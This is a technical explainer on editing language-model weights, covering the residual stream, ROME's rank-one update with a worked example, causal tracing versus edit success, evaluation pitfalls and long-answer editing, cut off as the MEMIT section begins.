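# Editing the weights of language models: what it can change, and why a change to one layer may not be enough

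## How a transformer layer writes its output, and what counts as an edit

Model editing methods change a small part of a trained language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model answers certain prompts differently and everything else as before. A large model has billions of weights, and most editing methods alter only one matrix or a few matrices. A typical edit changes a fact that the model states. For example, an unedited model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and the edited model should continue it with "Paris". Researchers often choose false facts on purpose because the model cannot have learned them in training, so the new answer must come from the edit. In practice, people would want to correct outdated facts, such as the name of a prime minister. Some edits aim to change behaviour instead of facts.

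Retraining a large model for every new fact takes too much time and computation, and fine-tuning (continued training on a few new examples) often erases older knowledge, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Putting the fact in the prompt leaves the weights alone, but then a system has to find and add the right fact for each question, whereas an edited model takes the same computation to run as the original. This saving may not justify editing, because Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a simple system that adds facts to the prompt beat every weight-editing method they tested.

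### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to as many as tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

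Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings information to a token position from earlier positions, and no other part of the network moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, processes each position separately. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, with $x$ for the hidden state, the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

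$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the feed-forward block. Usually the feed-forward block takes $x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l}$ as its input, so it works on the result of attention in the same layer. In some models, among them GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model common in editing research, the two blocks run side by side on $x_i^{l-1}$. The sum has the same three terms either way.

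Substituting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives the final state as one long sum:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}\right).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A path called a skip connection carries each block's input past the block unchanged. A vector that one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier vectors by reading a direction in the stream and writing back its negative.

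The token position where an edit takes effect matters as much as the layer it changes. The model has to produce the city name at the end of the prompt, several tokens after "Needle". Anything a feed-forward block adds at "Needle" can affect that answer only if attention in a later layer carries it to the end of the prompt.

### The feed-forward block as a lookup memory

The feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

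$$m = W_{\text{down}}\, k, \qquad k = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{up}}\, \gamma(x + a)\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the input to a standard size, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it from $d$ numbers to a wider vector, typically of $4d$ numbers. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, for instance by setting negative ones to zero. The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ then maps the result back to $d$ numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. With a width of $4d$, the two matrices have $8d^2$ weights per layer, compared with $4d^2$ for attention, so about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters are in feed-forward blocks.

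Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this block as a memory. Leaving aside constant terms, its output is a weighted sum,

$$m = \sum_j k_j\, v_j,$$

in which $v_j$ is the $j$-th column of the down-projection and the weight $k_j$ depends on how well the input matches the $j$-th row of the first matrix. Each row detects a pattern, and the matching column is what the block adds when the pattern occurs. To test this they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs per layer, sampled 160 of the pairs, and collected for each the 25 text fragments that gave it the highest weight. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every pair. One pair responded to text about television shows, another to phrases that end in a time range. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly a matter of shared wording, those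 in the upper layers more often of shared topic.

The same experiments showed that a block's output blends many columns, which is a reason not to look for a fact in a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the whole block's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single column.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat the whole vector $k$ that enters the down-projection as one key and the whole output $W_{\text{down}}k$ as one value. On this view the down-projection is a linear associative memory, a matrix $W$ that stores many pairs by satisfying $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are keys and the columns of $V$ are the corresponding values. Most editing papers use "key" and "value" in this sense, which is unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention. *Transformer Key-Value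 Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the block in much the same way, as a module that computes activations as keys and then adds up the feature vectors associated with them.

Any matrix can be read as a store of key-value pairs, so the algebra alone does not show that a given matrix stores facts. The claim that the down-projections of certain layers hold what the model has learned about the Space Needle is empirical. To test it, researchers have to change those matrices and see how the model's answers change.

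### Stating the editing problem

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. The running example is (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes this as $(s, r, o \to o^*)$, where $o^*$ is the new object, here Paris.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define success in terms of the model's behaviour. Let $f_\theta$ be the original model with weights $\theta$, let $f_{\theta'}$ be the edited one, and let $y^*$ be the new answer. Then for any prompt $q$

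$$f_{\theta'}(q) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } q \in I \\ f_\theta(q) & \text{if } q \in O, \end{cases}$$

where $I$, the scope of the edit, contains the edited prompt and its close relatives, and $O$ contains the prompts that have nothing to do with it. Taken literally the formula leaves a gap. If the Space Needle is in Paris, the answer to "Which country is the Space Needle in?" should change too, but to France and not to Paris. Consequences of this sort are where much of the difficulty of editing lies.

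Nobody can list every prompt in $I$ and $O$, so in practice an editor works with samples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the general aim as a sum of two losses,

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\hat\theta}\; \sum_{i \in \text{edits}} \mathcal{L}_1\!\left(f_{\hat\theta}(q_i), y_i\right) + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{others}} \mathcal{L}_2\!\left(f_{\hat\theta}(q_j), y_j\right),$$

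in which the first sum rewards the new answers, the second punishes changes to the model's existing answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Minimising this directly is expensive, because the second sum has to cover a very large sample of unrelated text.

Locate-then-edit methods get round the expense by moving the problem into a single matrix. They first choose the layers and the token position that matter for a fact, and then look for a change $\Delta$ to the down-projection $W$ there. In the version given in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the task is

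$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)\,k_i = v_i \text{ for every edit } i.$$

$K_0$ holds keys that represent the knowledge to preserve, and $V_0 = WK_0$ holds the values the original matrix returns for them. The quantity to minimise is therefore $\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert_F^2$, the total squared change in those values. In the running example, $k_i$ is the key at the token "Needle" and $v_i$ is a value chosen to make the model continue with "Paris". For a single fact, the solution is a rank-one matrix, which is a column vector times a row vector.

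This version is much easier to solve, but it differs from the problem Yao and colleagues define. It constrains only the vector that one matrix returns at one position. All the later layers come between that vector and the word the model outputs, and the equation has no term for them.

### Four measures of success

Three of the four standard measures share one formula. For a set $S$ of test prompts $q$ with expected answers $y$, the score is the share of prompts on which the edited model's most likely answer is the expected one:

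$$\text{score}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim S}\; \mathbb{1}\!\left\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta'}(y' \mid q) = y\right\}.$$

Reliability, or efficacy in some papers, is this score on the edited prompts themselves. Generalization is the score on paraphrases of them, and portability is the score on prompts whose answers follow from the new fact. Locality, also known as specificity, compares the edited model with the original on a set $O$ of unrelated prompts:

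$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim O}\; \mathbb{1}\!\left\{f_{\theta'}(q) = f_\theta(q)\right\}.$$

| Measure | Example prompt | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
| Generalization | Visitors can find the Space Needle in the city of | Paris |
| Locality | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Seattle, as before |
| Portability | The Space Needle is in the country of | France |

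Yao and colleagues introduced portability because the usual paraphrase tests changed only a few words, so a model could pass them without handling anything the new fact implies. They test portability by replacing the subject with an alias, reversing the question (from the new object back to the subject), or requiring one further step of inference, as in the France example.

Papers often use looser measures than these definitions. On their own test set, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new object has become more probable than the old one. If an edit changes a landmark's city from Seattle to Paris, a model that gives Paris 2 percent and Seattle 1 percent passes, though it would most likely print neither. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, the old object must remain more probable than the new one.

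Many evaluations of locality compare the edited model with a human-written answer key, not with the model before the edit. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of the standard locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its responses agreed with the answer key on only about a third of them. Because the model already disagreed with the key on the rest, a wrong answer to those questions after an edit is not evidence of damage. They recommend comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which needs no answer key.

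### The test sets

ZsRE is a question-answering set in which each record combines a fact to edit with a paraphrase and an unrelated question. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of these records. They also built CounterFact, because ZsRE could not distinguish a change of wording from a change of fact. CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. Each typically comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. MQuAKE tests portability with questions that chain two to four facts, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak. It has 9,218 instances with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes in the world.

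Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each MQuAKE question and generously count an instance as correct if the model gets any one of them right. Most experiments use a subset of 3,000 instances, and *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of them an edit belonging to another instance changed the correct answer. When a tester applies the edits of many instances together, a model that used all of them properly would be marked wrong on those instances. Zhong and colleagues repaired the subset in September 2024, so older results with many simultaneous edits need some caution. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on multi-step questions can advance only with reliable evaluations.

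### Feeding in the answer, or letting the model write it

All these scores also depend on how the tester obtains the model's answer. Under teacher forcing, the tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and checks whether the model's most likely token at each position of the answer is the correct one. In free generation, the tester supplies only the question, and the model produces one token at a time, adding each to its input, until it produces a stop signal.

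Suppose an edit is meant to change a man's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Teacher forcing supplies the word "Massachusetts", after which "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict whatever the question was. Even if the edit failed completely and the model would have begun with "Illinois", it can still score three words out of four. In free generation, the model would continue from "Illinois" and give the wrong answer.

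Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. If "Paris" is a single token, both methods check the same first prediction and differ only in how they treat what comes next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows edited models that give the right answer and then go wrong. One keeps repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another correctly begins with "April 1st" but then claims that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. Scoring that cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer misses both errors. When Yang and colleagues switched to free generation, along with more realistic prompts, stopping rules and grading, average success was 38.5 percent, compared with roughly 96 percent in earlier work.

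## Writing one fact into one feed-forward matrix

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, to test whether the down-projection of a middle layer stores facts. If it does, writing one new key-value pair into the matrix should change one fact and leave the others alone. To make an edit, ROME reads a key from the model, searches for a value that produces the new answer, and computes the weight change that maps the key to that value while changing the matrix's outputs for other keys as little as possible. Many later methods keep this sequence. Meng and colleagues chose the matrix using a separate experiment called causal tracing.

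### Finding a layer by causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much a single hidden state contributes to a correct answer. The researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model processes the prompt normally, and they save every hidden state. In the second they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model then has little information about which landmark the prompt concerns, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable. The third run repeats the noisy one with a single change: at one token and one layer, the researchers put the saved state back and let the later layers continue from there. The gain in probability is the indirect effect of that state,

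$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P\!\left(o \mid \text{noisy subject},\ x_i^{l}\ \text{restored}\right) - P\!\left(o \mid \text{noisy subject}\right).$$

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, could already complete correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. States near the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them. Unexpectedly, states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "le" in "Needle") also had large effects. Restoring the layer 15 state at that token raised the probability of the correct word by 8.7 percentage points on average.

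A hidden state includes the outputs of both feed-forward and attention blocks, so this result alone does not show which kind of block matters. Restoring the output of a single block had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs this way recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. In a further test, they restored a hidden state in an early layer but kept the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that these states matter because feed-forward blocks in later layers process them.

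Meng and colleagues inferred from these traces that middle feed-forward blocks take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They chose to edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is near the centre of the range where feed-forward outputs had the most effect. They conjectured that any middle layer could hold a given fact equally well.

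ROME always uses the subject's last token, which is the decisive one on average, but in some prompts an earlier token mattered more. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", and in one about the location of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi".

### Choosing the key and the value

The key is the vector that enters the down-projection at the subject's last token. It varies with whatever text comes before the subject, so ROME averages it over several short prefixes $x_j$ that the model generates at random:

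$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Meng and colleagues used 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten tokens long. Without them, a combined score for efficacy, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

To find the value, ROME leaves all weights as they are and treats the feed-forward output at the subject's last token as a free vector $z$. Gradient descent adjusts $z$, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

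$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\!\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right),$$

where $P_z$ denotes the model's probabilities when $z$ replaces the block's normal output. The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$, here "Paris", after the prompt $p$. The second compares the model's predictions with and without the replacement on the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", and penalises any difference. The best $z$ becomes $v^*$.

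The second term is there because the key identifies only the subject. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Needle" cannot depend on later words, so the key is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect. The edit therefore changes the block's output for every question about the Space Needle, and the new value has to encode the new city without changing the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is.

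The search for $v^*$ runs through all the later layers, so it accounts for how they process $v^*$, but only for the prompts in the formula.

### Deriving the weight change

Once $k^*$ and $v^*$ are known, the rest is linear algebra. Let the columns of $K$ be ordinary keys, and let $C = KK^{\top}$. This matrix is proportional to the uncentred covariance of those keys, which is the average of $kk^{\top}$, and the constant factor cancels out below. Meng and colleagues estimated this covariance from 100,000 keys, taken from all tokens in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, not only subject names.

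With a single edit, the locate-then-edit problem is to minimise $\lVert \Delta K \rVert_F^2$ subject to $(W+\Delta)k^* = v^*$. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective, halved here for convenience, with a vector of multipliers, $\Lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta,\Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta K \rVert_F^2 - \Lambda^{\top}\!\left((W+\Delta)k^* - v^*\right).$$

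Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

$$\Delta C = \Lambda k^{*\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top},$$

because $C$ is symmetric and, by assumption, invertible. This is already a column times a row. To find the column, put $\Delta$ back into the constraint:

$$Wk^* + \Lambda\,\underbrace{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}_{\text{a single number}} = v^*.$$

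Dividing by that number completes the formula:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}.$$

A rank-one change can alter every weight in the matrix, though it has little freedom in what it does with them. Multiplying $\Delta$ by any other key $k$ shows how far the edit moves the value stored there:

$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}\,\left(v^* - Wk^*\right).$$

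The edit changes each key's value by some fraction of the same vector, the edited key's new value minus its old one. The fraction depends on the key. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for keys that have no overlap with it, where overlap is measured using $C^{-1}$.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that $W$ is the $2\times2$ identity matrix, so each key returns itself, and that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v^* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

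One text sample that would produce this $C$ contains the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. The matrix currently returns $(1,1)$ for $k^*$, so the edit has to add $(2,0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k^* = (0.25,\,1)$, and its product with $k^*$ is $1.25$. Dividing $(2,0)$ by $1.25$ gives $\Lambda = (1.6,\,0)$, and therefore

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

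| Key | Value before | Value after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2.0, as intended |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | 1.6 |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 0 |

The edited key overlaps equally with the common and the rare key, but the edit changes the output for the rare key four times as much. An edit that ignored $C$ would use the row $(1,1)$ and change both outputs by 1. Its total squared change over the five ordinary keys in the sample would be 5, while ROME's is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$. ROME's total is lower because it changes the output less for the common key, which appears four times in the sample, and more for the rare key, which appears once.

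The update therefore protects existing knowledge in proportion to how often its keys appear in the sample, and it does not guarantee that any particular fact is preserved. In a real model, an obscure landmark whose key is similar to the Space Needle's would be poorly protected, because it contributes almost nothing to an average over Wikipedia. Even a small movement may change the model's answer, since the later layers determine how a movement of 1.6 affects the next word.

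### What ROME achieved in 2022

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning a single down-projection matrix, with and without a limit on how much any weight could change. The table gives their percentages on CounterFact, from 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The scores use their loose criterion, which compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects.

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
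|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every method compared could make the model give the new answer to the edited prompt. Fine-tuning without a limit on weight changes also produced that answer for neighbouring subjects, and fine-tuning with a limit often failed on paraphrases. ROME was the only method that did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, which was the main claim made for it in 2022. On ZsRE, where the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, ROME scored 99.8 percent on edited prompts and 88.1 percent on paraphrases with GPT-2 XL.

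ROME's CounterFact scores also fall under a stricter measure of success. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ROME on 1,000 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the most probable next token. ROME succeeded on 99.4 percent of edited prompts but only 71.9 percent of paraphrases.

Edited models sometimes wrote impressive text. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond near the island, a detail not in the edit. The models also made errors that the scores don't measure. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text over that from capped fine-tuning as more consistent with the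 new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

ROME also writes facts in one direction only. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they have different subjects and therefore different keys. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Their later method spreads many edits over several layers.

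### Tracing does not find the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects, and they took the match as evidence that they had located the facts. But both results were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each individual fact is stored, then a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18, for example, should be a good candidate for editing at that layer.

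Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, including layer 6, the usual choice for this model. They measured success as the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For each fact and layer, they also computed what share of the lost probability causal tracing recovered when restoring five layers at a time.

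Many facts had their strongest traces well outside the layers that editors normally change, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still edited these facts at layer 6 with an average success of 99 percent. The correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. When Hase and colleagues used regression to predict success, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

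ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7 percent. Hase and colleagues' further experiments largely address this limitation. They reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL and with ZsRE. They also made the editing task more like tracing, using variants in which an edit had to erase a known fact, strengthen it, restore the answer that the model had given to the noisy prompt, or force the correct answer out of a noisy prompt. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

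Hase and colleagues thus refuted the assumption that one should edit a fact where tracing finds it, but not the tracing results themselves. Feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token still appear to play a large part in recall, and on average that token is still the best one for ROME to edit. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, whereas an editor needs to know where a change will alter the output. Hase and colleagues hypothesized that these places can differ because each block adds to a running sum, so a large enough vector from one layer may override what several others contribute. This explanation is consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact, but they also found it puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

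Later work mostly agrees. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a refined version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of three models, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole test set. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, one fixed layer reached 98.7 percent accuracy on the edited prompts, against 100 percent for layers chosen fact by fact. On WikiBio, a harder set, accuracy was 82.6 percent with the fixed layer, 89.0 percent with layers chosen fact by fact, and only 68.9 percent with the layer selected by causal tracing. An editor can find a good fixed layer by trying several on a separate set of facts.

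A trace can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech as input, layers and word positions with higher tracing effects also gave better edits. This does not contradict the fact-by-fact result, because it compares averages for layers and positions, as the original comparison by Meng and colleagues did.

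Conversely, we can't infer much from a successful edit about where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given location and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the full model. ROME's high scores show that a middle down-projection is a good place to write a fact, but they are weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

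### An edit without a backward pass

ROME's search for $v^*$ needs repeated backward passes, in which the computer works back from the output to find how each earlier vector affects the error. Katz and colleagues studied what these passes contribute and found that a cruder edit can work without them.

Their starting point is the form of the gradient. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the down-projection is $\delta k^{\top}$, where $k$ is the key at that token and $\delta$ is an error vector that the backward pass delivers. At the top of the model, ignoring normalisation, the error vector at the last token is

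$$\delta = (p_t - 1)\,e_t + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\, e_j,$$

where $t$ is the target token, $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $e_j$ is that token's vector in the output matrix. When the target is improbable, the largest term is roughly $-e_t$. Training subtracts the gradient, so it adds the target's vector to what the block writes. Skip connections also carry this error vector back to the earlier layers, where further terms join it, and Katz and colleagues could still recognise the target word in the error vectors of most layers.

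They therefore put $e_t$ directly in place of the backward pass. Their "forward pass shift" runs the model once on the prompt, records the key $k_n$ at the last token, and sets

$$W' = W + \eta\, e_t\, k_n^{\top}.$$

In GPT-2 XL, the forward pass shift worked best at layer 35 with a step size $\eta$ of 0.24. On the same 1,000 records, it matched ROME's 99.4 percent on edited prompts but reached only 41.6 percent on paraphrases, against ROME's 71.9. For neighbouring subjects, the model gave the correct answer 11.2 percent of the time before editing, 10.9 percent after ROME and 6.0 percent after the shift.

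This may be because ROME reads its key at the subject, while the forward pass shift reads it at the end of the prompt, where the vector also reflects the wording of the question. A paraphrase may produce a different key, while a prompt about another subject, such as "Pike Place Market is in the city of", may produce a similar one and receive the same push towards "Paris". Katz and colleagues suspect that such shared activation patterns explain the damage to neighbours. The method also has no $C^{-1}$ to reduce the edit's effect on common keys, and it writes only the first token of a longer answer. Katz and colleagues present it as a case study, not as a rival to ROME, and warn that high scores on the edited prompt can make a mere push towards one output look like an edit of knowledge.

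The crude edit barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, though. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 93.6 before the edit and 93.7 after it. After ROME edits, it averaged 137.4 with a standard deviation of 786, so a few of these edits must have damaged the model badly.

### How long an answer one vector can carry

"Paris" is an easy target because it is a single token. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that 98 percent of CounterFact's target objects are a single token under Llama 3's tokenizer. High scores on CounterFact are therefore weak evidence of success with longer answers, where one vector at one token of the prompt has to guide everything the model writes.

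To measure the effect of length, Park and Jo took facts from another collection and grouped them by the number of tokens in the new answer, with 200 facts at each length. They edited the facts into the models with the multi-layer successor to ROME, which searches for its target vector in much the same way. Between one token and four, success fell only slightly in two ordinary left-to-right models, but it collapsed in two masked diffusion models, which begin with a row of blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, in any order.

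| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 8B (left to right) | Qwen2.5 7B (left to right) | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Dream 7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Park and Jo found that edits to diffusion models failed on four-token answers mainly because of how the vector was optimised, rather than because a single vector has no room for four tokens. The search had optimised the vector only for an input in which the whole answer was blank, but during generation the model also processes partly filled answers. Park and Jo took LLaDA edits that predicted every token correctly from the blank state and filled in one correct token. At least one of the remaining predictions then went wrong in 33 to 53 percent of cases. When they included randomly chosen partly filled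 answers in the search, without changing how the weights were updated, success on four-token answers rose from 0.27 to 0.73 in LLaDA and from 0.34 to 0.80 in Dream. Left-to-right models avoid this particular mismatch because the search already scores each token given the ones before it.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, found that leading methods for editing left-to-right models performed poorly on targets of more than about 100 tokens, a limit they call an "efficacy barrier". They give two reasons. Long passages of code or mathematics often have a very low probability before the edit, so the vector has to cause a much larger shift. The influence of one token in the prompt also weakens as the answer moves further away from it. Their formal proposition defines the best score that a single vector can reach but does not derive how that score depends on length, so the evidence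 for a decline with length is experimental.

Their remedy, AnyEdit, uses more vectors. It cuts the target text into chunks and searches for a separate vector for each chunk, at a token just before the chunk begins, with the earlier chunks already in place. It then writes all the resulting key-value pairs into the weights together. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) compared this with one-vector editing on texts up to 458 tokens long, including proofs, code, news and poetry. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with the target wording on a scale from 0 to 100. In Llama 3.1 8B, one-vector editing scored 42.6 and chunked editing scored 72.6. In Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 58.5 and 81.8.

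Adding vectors brings back the problem from the two-dimensional example, because each pair disturbs the others. Tian and colleagues show that the interference between two chunks is at most the size of the vector change times $|k_t^{\top} A\, k_j|$, where $k_t$ and $k_j$ are the chunks' keys and $A$ plays the role of $C^{-1}$. Chunks with similar keys partly overwrite each other. AnyEdit cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of an expression. Tian and colleagues cut it where the model gives the next token the lowest probability, which makes the keys less alike, and this raised the scores to 75.0 and 85.3. Fine-tuning on the same texts reached more than 99 in both models, so the models can learn answers of this length, and the shortfall comes from trying to write them through one or a few vectors.

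Part of the length effect in diffusion models is still unexplained. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds Park and Jo's half-finished answers to a different editor and tests it on LLaDA with everyday questions. With this change, the success rate no longer fell with each additional token, but edits to one-word answers still succeeded more often than edits to answers of several words.

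## Writing many facts across several layers

ROME writes one fact into one matrix. To change thousands of facts, one could run it once per fact, but each run also shifts the values that earlier runs wrote. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tests this in GPT-J with 10,000 facts from ZsRE. After the edits, the model answered 21.0 percent of the edited prompts correctly, down from 26.4 percent before any editing, and its score on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 0.9 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning did better, with 69.6 percent on the edited prompts. The paper's own method, MEMIT, computes the changes for all the facts together and spreads them over several layers. It scored 96.7 percent on edited prompts, 89.7 percent on paraphrases and 26.6 percent on unrelated questions.

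### MEMIT step by step

MEMIT edits the down-projections of several consecutive layers. Meng and colleagues chose these layers by causal tracing, and in GPT-J they are layers 3 to 8. Later papers mostly edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B and layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL.

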